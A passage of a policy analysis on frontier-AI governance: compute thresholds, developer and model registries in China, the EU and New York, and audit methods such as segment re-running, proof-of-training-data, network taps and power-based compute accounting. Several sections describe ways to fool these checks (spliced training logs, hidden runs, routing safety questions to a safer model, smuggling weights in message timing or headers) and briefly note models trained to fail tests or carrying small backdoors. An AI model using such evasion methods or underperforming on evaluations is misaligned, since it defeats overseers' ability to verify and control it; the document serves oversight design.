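Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements and found that most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small models had gained much less than earlier estimates implied. A rate measured on frontier models may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a small developer can catch up.

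Developers are training larger models, so more models cross any fixed threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months.

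These two trends call for opposite corrections. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold as training runs grow. A regulator concerned about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, should lower it as training a model with that ability takes less compute. The EU has mostly chosen the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Raising the threshold would fit that definition, but it would also exempt older models whose abilities are no less dangerous than before.

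France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the official text still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations in late July.

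Changing the threshold is harder in the United States. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution.

### Training compute as a guide to ability

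Recent evidence suggests that training compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are more capable, which is a separate problem from thresholds going out of date. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which at the time improved performance more efficiently than a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the change may have been temporary.

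Models can also gain ability after training by "reasoning", which means generating a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much compute. Training compute was the same in both tests, so a threshold based on it would not reflect the difference.

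Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of its R1 model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, though compute used to generate private training data with the parent does. A developer could therefore teach a model well below the threshold much of what one above it has learned.

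### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, criticized these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She noted, for example, that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B within a year. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for Falcon. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

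Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter for selecting which models deserve a closer look. They would not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. On this view, selecting a harmless model does little harm, because the closer look will show that it is harmless.

This reply works well for models above the threshold, provided that someone examines them. The EU comes close to this, since a developer can submit test results to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because those reduce the risk without changing the model's capabilities. California has no such procedure, and its law defines any foundation model trained with more than 10^26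 operations as a frontier model, however it performs.

The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold, because a model the filter misses is not examined. The European Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but someone must first notice it. California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require further legislation.

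### Alternatives to a compute threshold

California's law includes criteria that are useful for comparing the alternatives. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

| What triggers the duties | What an auditor must know | Main weakness |
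|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip-hours, utilization, parameter and token counts, and the origin of the weights | Loosely related to ability |
| Capability | How the model performs when testers try to bring out its full ability | Hard to know before training |
| Company revenue or spending | Accounts of the company and its affiliates | Unrelated to any particular model |
| Total compute owned or rented | Every chip the company controls, including through affiliates | Covers companies that train nothing |

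A capability threshold addresses the danger most directly. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation, calls capability evaluations the best metric but accepts that compute could provide legal certainty in the near term. However, a model may score poorly because it lacks the ability, because the testers asked the wrong questions, or because the developer trained it to fail. An auditor would need extensive access to the model to tell these apart, and would get a firm answer only after the developer had built it.

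Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already prepare accounts for tax authorities and investors. But a laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. In California it would still be a frontier developer, but it would not have the duties reserved for large ones. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not fix this, because a company must meet both the spending and the revenue test to count as large. Spending alone would be a better measure of such a laboratory, though an auditor would have to decide which salaries, chips and data purchases belong to AI development. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue that the law should regulate companies with large AI research budgets instead of individual models.

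A threshold on total compute would apply to a company's computing capacity, however the company used it. At 40% utilization, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a threshold set at that capacity would cover any company with enough H100s to complete a training run of that size within a year. A developer could not avoid it by reclassifying a failed experiment or publishing its synthetic data. But a provider in Johor with 10,000 chips would also exceed the threshold, even if it never trained a model, unless the law assigned rented chips to the customer. If it did, the auditor would have to combine the customer's chip inventory with rental records from every provider the customer uses.

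## Registries of developers and models

A compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but officials can't enforce those duties against a company or a model they don't know about. A registry would give them a list to work from. China already has one with more than a thousand entries, the European Union requires developers to notify it of their largest models, and New York opened a registration portal in November 2026.

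### What an entry would hold

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed one of the most detailed designs. Each entry would describe the developer, the model's size and architecture, the training compute and data, the hardware, the security measures, the test results, the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release. To enforce rules, officials would also want a fingerprint of the weights, the training site and someone to call after an accident. For Heron, the hypothetical model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the EU's method of counting, an entry might look like this:

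| Field | Heron's entry | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, parent company, main owners | Find out whom to fine or sue |
| Version | Heron 1.0, no earlier version | Establish which release an accident involved |
| Weight fingerprint | Hash of the weights file | Check whether a copy in a data center is the registered model |
| Size and data | 1 trillion parameters, 11.7 trillion tokens | Recalculate the pre-training compute |
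| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | See which laws apply |
| Training site | Data center, number of chips, dates | Compare the entry with chip and cloud records |
| Test results | Scores on tests of help with weapons and hacking | Decide whether to look more closely |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, customer checks, security for the weights | Judge after an accident whether the developer kept its word |
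| Incident contact | A named person and two deputies | Reach the developer within hours |

Some fields can be checked against others. At six operations per parameter per token, 1 trillion parameters and 11.7 trillion tokens give 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the compute figure for Heron's pre-training run. This check would expose a developer that understated only the compute, but the developer could understate the number of tokens as well.

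Developers could have to register a model before training it or before releasing it. The Asterisk essay on chip regulation would have them "preregister" large training runs, describing the planned model, its safety measures, the previous generation's test results and the tests they intend to run. Officials could then object before the developer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. But the final weights and their test results wouldn't exist yet, so the developer would have to complete the entry later. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before public deployment, then confirm or update the entry twice a year.

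Officials would also have to decide who may read the entries. If only the government can read them, developers' secrets are safer, but customers, researchers and competitors can't point out a false entry. As a compromise, they could publish the developer's name, the version and the fingerprint and keep the rest confidential. Publishing the fingerprint would do the developer little harm, because nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from a hash.

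### The 2023 proposal for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that registration was the simplest way to change this. Each country would set a threshold near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers of larger models would have to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the weights or the data itself. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry.

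The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Under a registry that only informs the government, a developer can release a model without registering it and risk a fine. If registration is a condition of release, the unregistered model is itself illegal, so a bank or cloud provider has good reason to ask for proof of registration before using it. Neither kind of registry requires an official to decide that the model is safe, whereas a licensing system would.

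Hadfield and colleagues did not want to attach safety standards to registration, at least at first. But the penalties they propose for inadequate or deceptive disclosure include removal from the registry, which would amount to a ban because nobody could then lawfully use the model. The authority would therefore have some of the power of a licensing body, though only over developers that fail to disclose properly.

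One argument for the proposal is that registration is already common. Companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens all register. McKernon and colleagues add that EU law requires chemical suppliers to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. They also note that a company that registers must name an agent to receive legal papers, so that courts and regulators can reach it. When McKernon and colleagues wrote, few AI-specific rules required even this much.

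Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those that deserve a closer look, because a company with something to hide would avoid registering. This works only if someone notices that the company is missing, and the registry itself cannot show that.

Others want more than registration. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting before release. It describes how the US government used an export-control directive to effectively suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. A registry could have given those officials the test results and a contact at Anthropic, but not a standard for deciding whether the flaw justified a suspension.

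### China's filing system

China has the largest of the working registries. It began with algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file those algorithms with the government and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply the technology.

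A separate process with the same focus on public opinion and social mobilization now covers generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Providers file each service through their local office, and the national regulator publishes the result. If an app only calls a filed model over the internet, its provider registers it with the local office instead.

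By October 31, 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filed services grew by two-thirds in ten months, and registered apps or functions more than doubled.

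Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Any user can therefore notice a missing number, so enforcement takes much less work than inspecting companies. Officials also gain leverage, because an app can't display a number it hasn't received. Services generally complete the filing before a public launch, so in practice it works more like a license than the word "filing" suggests.

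The formal penalties are small. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a provider that has not filed and refuses to do so faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), though officials can also order it to suspend updates to its content.

The list is a poor register of dangerous models. It includes small chatbots because the public can use them, but a laboratory could train a very capable model and use it only internally without having to file anything.

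### The EU's notification duty and database

Hadfield and colleagues criticized a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have put details of models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database. Article 52 of the final Act instead requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes clear that the model will. Because developers have to estimate the total in advance, the notice may be due before training begins. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk without revealing trade secrets. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

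The public database still covers high-risk AI systems, which include many programs for credit scoring and hiring. Providers must register these systems before putting them on the market. Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing and migration go into a closed section. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so it is too early to judge how well the database works.

This database lists uses of AI rather than models. Its required fields cover the provider and the system's purpose and status, but do not expressly include the general-purpose model the system is built on. If researchers found a serious flaw in Heron, an official could not simply look up which credit-scoring programs use it. A rule like China's, which requires apps to name their model, would make that search much easier.

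### New York's portal

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, also takes effect on January 1. DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, will run the system.

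The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the law's registration section, forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, these are everyone who has held at least 5% at any time in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes or the model changes hands.

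The statute does not require developers to name their models in the statement, so New York's registry is a list of developers, in line with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favor. DIGIT can ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office." Until it does, information about models will come mainly from the transparency reports that developers publish on their own websites. The amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires those reports to cover matters such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The law does not require the reports to include training compute, the training site or a weight fingerprint.

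Developers must register to operate in New York, but they don't have to meet a safety standard to do so. The penalty for failing to register is also small. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of these daily fines would come to $365,000, or 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, about 800 times as much.

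The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document. She might argue that a missing disclosure statement is such a document, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the two sets of penalties as distinct. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, The Paypers reported.

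| System | What it lists | When the entry is due | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filing | Services and apps | Generally before public launch | The list of filings, and numbers displayed in apps |
| EU notification | Models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will | A list of models |
| EU database | High-risk systems | Before the system goes on the market | Most entries |
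| New York's portal | Large developers | By January 1, 2027, then at each renewal | The disclosure list, without contact details |

### When a changed model needs a new entry

A registry that lists models has to define what counts as the same model. It can't rely on a hash of the weights for this, because changing one of Heron's trillion parameters produces a new hash, even though no user could notice the change. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash, so the registry would have to prescribe a format. But the hash stays the same when the developer connects Heron to a web browser and a bank account, a change that may matter far more.

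| Change to Heron | Fingerprint | Cost of requiring a new entry | Cost of relying on the old entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new examples | Changes | A flood of entries for trivial changes | A version without safeguards keeps the original's good test results |
| Compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits | Changes | Repeated tests of nearly the same model | Officials miss any ability or safeguard that compression damaged |
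| Merging with another model's weights | Changes | Someone has to test a model that may have taken minutes to make | Two old entries apply, and neither developer made the result |
| Distillation into a smaller model | New weights | Officials must prove that the small model learned from Heron | The entry describes a different model |
| Same weights with new tools | Stays the same | An entry for every product | Test results understate what the system can do |

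Suppose the developer updates Heron every week and offers each update in three sizes. If every change to the weights needs a new entry, the developer will file 156 entries a year. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain the information only for the most capable model on each key measure. They propose updates twice a year, so the developer could end up revising the Heron family's entry only twice a year. But a version that scores lower on every ability test could still be the most dangerous if fine-tuning has removed its safeguards.

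Existing laws differ on when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whatever the original developer does after the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, it counts as the provider of a new one when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This keeps the number of notifications low, but fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards with little compute doesn't trigger a notification.

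New York requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. The developer knows its model best, but it also has fewer reports to write if it sets a high threshold.

New York's original clause on distilled models covered only those with abilities similar to the frontier model's, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law has no such clause, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Officials therefore don't have to prove where a model's abilities came from, but the law leaves out smaller distilled models.

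China comes closest to registering the same weights again when they appear in a new product. In September 2026 the regulator listed phone assistants from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun as separate entries, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Listing products separately is a sensible way to deal with new tools, but the number of entries grows with the number of products.

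A registry could reduce these costs by identifying every release without requiring new tests for each one. A computer that reads 1 gigabyte per second can hash Heron's weights in about half an hour, so the developer could automatically file a fingerprint for every release, along with the name of the model it came from. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices similarly records each product's model and version. New tests would be necessary only after a substantial change in training, tools or safeguards. Someone would still have to decide which changes are substantial, but officials could at least trace a version involved in an accident.

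Customers who use Heron over the internet can't hash its weights. They can check that the provider's registration number is genuine, but not that the registered model is the one answering them. Attestation could let them check this too, if the chips signed a hash of the weights they had loaded and the customer compared it with the hash in the registry.

### Models missing from the registry

Under the design by McKernon and colleagues, a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use, such as writing code or doing research, would not have to register the model before deploying it. New York's law has a similar gap. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a transparency report. The state's new testing center won't fill the gap either, because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's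 *New York will independently test AI models* points out.

But New York does cover some internal use. A large developer must register even if it only develops a frontier model in the state, and must regularly send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter, so the first summary is presumably due by the end of April 2027. Officials will learn what the developer concluded about its unreleased models, but not necessarily how many it has. Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

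When a model's weights are public, the registry may describe the original perfectly while nobody knows who has copies. Removing the model's entry would not delete those copies. A cloud provider could search its servers for files with the registered fingerprint, if its contracts allowed this, but changing one parameter would prevent a match. Comparing the weights themselves would identify a lightly modified copy, since most of its weights would still be close to the original's, but would not identify a distilled model, because its weights are new.

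A developer that hides a model won't appear in any of these lists, so officials need records from someone else. If both the developer and the data center have to register each large training run, as the Asterisk essay suggests, officials can compare the two lists.

Suppose Heron's developer rents 20,000 H100s for a year. At 40% utilization, the chips can perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. All the work on Heron, including failed experiments and safety tests, took 1.34 × 10^26. The remaining 1.16 × 10^26 is enough to train a second model above the US threshold. This gap gives the official a reason to ask the provider for power and network measurements, and then the developer for its logs. It doesn't prove that there is a hidden model, because the developer may have used the remaining compute to answer users' questions.

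This comparison works only if the model's entry names the data center, the dates and the number of chips. New York's disclosure statement includes none of these. If a developer owns its data center, officials would need a chip registry or electricity records instead of a provider's list. Smuggled chips would not appear in the chip registry or the developer's filings.

### Burden, theft and paper compliance

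New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised the objection about burdens when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. She wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, applies the registration duty only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, who must also pay the office's costs. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for the law at $10.4 million. If ten companies shared that equally, each would pay about $1 million, or 0.2% of $500 million in revenue.

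A high threshold removes most of the objection, but a registry could still affect small firms that use someone else's model. If the law forbids using unregistered models, a five-person company that builds an app on Heron has to check a list, which takes minutes. But if the company fine-tunes Heron and every fine-tuned version needs its own entry, it has to register and perhaps pay for tests. The rule on versions therefore affects small firms more than the threshold does.

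A registry that collects secrets from every leading developer would also attract thieves, including foreign intelligence services. Hadfield and colleagues reply that it would not hold the weights or training data, the most valuable things to steal. But a list of training sites and security measures could still help someone plan a theft. McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and keeping the registry secure. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from its freedom-of-information law, but DIGIT may share them with other government bodies, which would create more copies to protect.

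The most serious objection is that developers could file forms that nobody checks. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Supporters can reply that even an unchecked entry has legal value, because it identifies the company responsible and because proving that a company lied on a form is easier than proving that its model is unsafe. Investigators would still need evidence that the company lied.

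The US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins requires laboratories to disclose which agents they handle, who has access and what security they use. Officials verify the disclosures through inspections and run background checks on key staff. DIGIT could require comparable details about models in its disclosure statement, but it would then need staff who can check them, for example by comparing a training log with a cloud provider's bill.

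## The records an audit needs and how to check them

Audit artifacts are the records an auditor relies on, such as a developer's training log and a cloud provider's bill. Because the provider writes the bill, a developer that understates a training run in its log risks a mismatch with a record it does not control.

In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training. A commitment is a file's hash, which the developer hands over in advance. If the developer later changes the file, the hash will no longer match.

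| Artifact | Who makes it | What claim it supports | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Data-center owner | The site holds these chips and no others | A missing chip, or a sale that no inventory includes |
| Power and network logs | Cloud provider, or sensors that the auditor installs | The chips did the declared work and nothing else | More energy use or traffic than the declared work needs |
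| Training log with saved checkpoints | Developer | This code and data produced this model | A segment that gives a different result when the auditor re-runs it |
| Commitments to the training data | Developer, before training | The developer fixed the data and their order in advance | A file with a different hash, or a model with no trace of having learned from the data |
| Weight fingerprint | Developer, or a chip through attestation | The trained, tested and deployed models are the same | A different hash from the weights in use |
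| Evaluation report | Developer or outside tester | The model has or lacks some ability | A very different score from another tester |
| Safety framework | Developer | The developer has promised certain tests and precautions | A release that skipped one of them |
| Incident report | Developer | What went wrong, when and with which model | Server logs, or the account of a victim or employee |

Auditors cannot confirm a safety framework or an incident report by calculation. A framework is a set of promises, and it becomes useful evidence only when someone compares it with what the developer did. Auditors can usually believe the accidents that a company reports, because companies have little reason to invent them. Accidents that the company leaves out are harder to find, because an auditor can learn about them only from other people or records.

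### How the records fit together

Officials usually want to know things that depend on several records, such as whether the deployed model is the one that passed the safety tests. For Heron, the hypothetical model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, an auditor would have to link the chips to the training job, the job to the finished model, the model to the tests, and the tests to the deployed service.

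The chip inventory and power logs connect the chips to the job. Without them, the developer can give an honest account of Heron while training a second model on the same hardware. Re-running parts of the training log connects the job to the model, as long as the last checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the finished weights. If the fingerprints don't match, the developer could submit the log of a smaller run that stayed below a legal threshold and pass it off as Heron's.

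The test report needs the fingerprint too, or the developer could send the testers a more cautious copy of Heron. If nobody compares the fingerprint with the weights that serve users, the developer could also remove the safeguards after the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model in a trusted execution environment that confirms the weights and code are the same in the tests and in the service to users. The code needs checking because, as Baker and colleagues describe, a developer's software could hand safety-related questions to a different, safer model. Heron's fingerprint would still match even though another model was answering those questions.

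### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct way to check a training log is to repeat the training, but this would cost as much as the original run. Shavit therefore proposed repeating only short segments:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the code, data and settings it used in between.
2. It sends the auditor hashes of all these files, which commits it to one version of the log.
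3. The auditor picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the code and the data. The auditor confirms their hashes and repeats the training.
5. The auditor compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log.

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

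If 1% of a run's segments are false, checking 300 at random gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how long the run was, so sampling works best for very large runs.

Suppose the log of Heron's pre-training has 10,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them would take 3% of the original compute and cost about $8 million at the rental price used earlier. If the developer saved checkpoints ten times as often, re-running 300 of the shorter segments would cost about $800,000. But each checkpoint takes up at least two terabytes, so the developer would have to store at least 200,000 terabytes instead of 20,000.

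The formula holds only if the developer commits to the log without knowing or being able to predict which segments the auditor will pick, and if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching a developer with 1% false segments falls from 95% to 78%.

Random checks are also likely to miss false segments that are rare. A developer could splice together the records of two different runs and leave only one false segment in 10,000, at the join. A random check of 300 segments would have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend low-compute tests on every segment to catch splices.

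A developer could also hide the finished weights in the program, disguised as training data, and have the code copy them into the model. Re-running the program would reproduce the log exactly, so the auditor also has to confirm that the code trains a model.

#### Why honest results differ

Even an honestly reported training segment rarely gives exactly the same weights when it is rerun, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and even a single chip may vary the order between runs. Each training step builds on the last, so small differences can grow.

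The auditor therefore has to accept results that are close enough. One measure divides the distance between the two final sets of weights by the average distance that training moved them from the starting checkpoint. To set the tolerance, the auditor can repeat an honest segment several times and see how much the results vary. Using the same type of chip as the developer reduces the variation, but an auditor may not be able to get thousands of the newest chips.

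### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The idea of re-running segments comes from Jia and colleagues, who proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) as a way to settle who owns a model. Someone who has stolen the weights won't have the checkpoints that led to them, and they hoped that forging those checkpoints would take as much compute as training the model honestly. But in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang and colleagues demonstrated forgeries that worked against different versions of the check and needed a fraction of the compute of earlier ones. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

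Proof-of-learning isn't enough for a regulator, because a company hiding illegal training might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data. The developer must convince the auditor that one particular dataset produced the weights, and no feasible amount of compute should be enough to forge the evidence.

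One defense fixes the random choices in training. The developer hashes the whole dataset, and the result determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document completely changes the order, so the developer can't arrange the data to steer the model toward weights chosen in advance.

Their other defense uses a quirk of training: for a while, a model predicts the text it has just seen unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this for each piece of text:

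memorization = average error on unseen text − error on this text

If the log is true, memorization of a segment's data should peak at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The auditor can test this on 1% of the data without repeating any training. According to Choi and colleagues, their new tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, which for Heron's pre-training would cost about $3.5 million. They tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to 1 billion parameters. They then simulated four kinds of fraud on GPT-2:

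| Fraud | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the logs of two runs to hide the early data of one | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Smooths over the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints had not memorized their supposed data |
| Adding data | Trains on undeclared data as well | Unusually large weight changes, which re-running the segment confirmed |
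| Leaving out data | Claims more training data than it used | Less memorization of the declared data than expected |

The memorization test can't find added data, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Re-running did detect added code from GitHub, even when it made up only 5% of a segment. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data to just a few segments could escape both tests. A very small change to the weights, which may be enough to plant a backdoor in the model, could also pass as ordinary variation between machines.

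The largest gap is reinforcement learning. The developer can't commit to data the model hasn't generated yet, so the defense based on data order doesn't work. This mattered little in 2023, but reinforcement learning and fine-tuning now account for almost a quarter of Heron's training compute as the EU counts it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, to rule out methods that would help a forger, but nobody has shown that this works.

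These results are useful, but they come from models with at most a thousandth of Heron's parameters, and Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal. The tests also depend on the auditor being allowed to see the code, data and weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI, mostly through international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include proof of training.

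### Network taps

All of these methods check work that the developer has declared. To find undeclared work, the auditor needs measurements from the data center itself. One option is a network tap, a device that copies or hashes the data passing through a cable.

Taps between individual chips would reveal the most but would be hard to install. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary parts, and that a tap on the fastest links could fill a one-terabyte drive in about a second. The taps would therefore record only random samples, and nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

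*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping only the cables that connect the data center to the outside. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the auditor receives the hashes while the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that has misreported 0.1% of its records.

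This would make it harder to get a secretly trained model's weights out, but it would not stop a developer from training the model. The developer might try to smuggle the weights out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of message headers, so the device also evens out the timing and rewrites the headers. An employee could also carry two terabytes of weights out of the building on a drive, and the design relies on physical security to prevent that. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

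### Accounting for compute with power readings

An auditor can also measure electricity use, since every operation takes energy. Compute accounting compares the total compute a data center used with the amount its declared jobs account for. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this: count chip-hours and assume the declared jobs ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from power readings, or check that the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

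Counting chip-hours is the simplest check, but it can lead an auditor to accuse honest developers. The earlier run of 10^26 FLOP occupied 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. If the auditor assumes a competent developer would reach 50%, the same run should have taken only 80% of those chip-hours. The other 20% could have gone to a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or the developer's software may just have been inefficient. If the auditor assumes 40% instead, a developer that reaches 50% can hide a run of that size.

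#### Recognizing the kind of work

Power readings from an auditor's own sensors, like the measurements cloud providers collect, can help distinguish training from other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp attached a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their program separated training from answering users and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips themselves, but detection fell to 43% for the best-disguised training. A developer could also falsify those readings, because it controls the chips.

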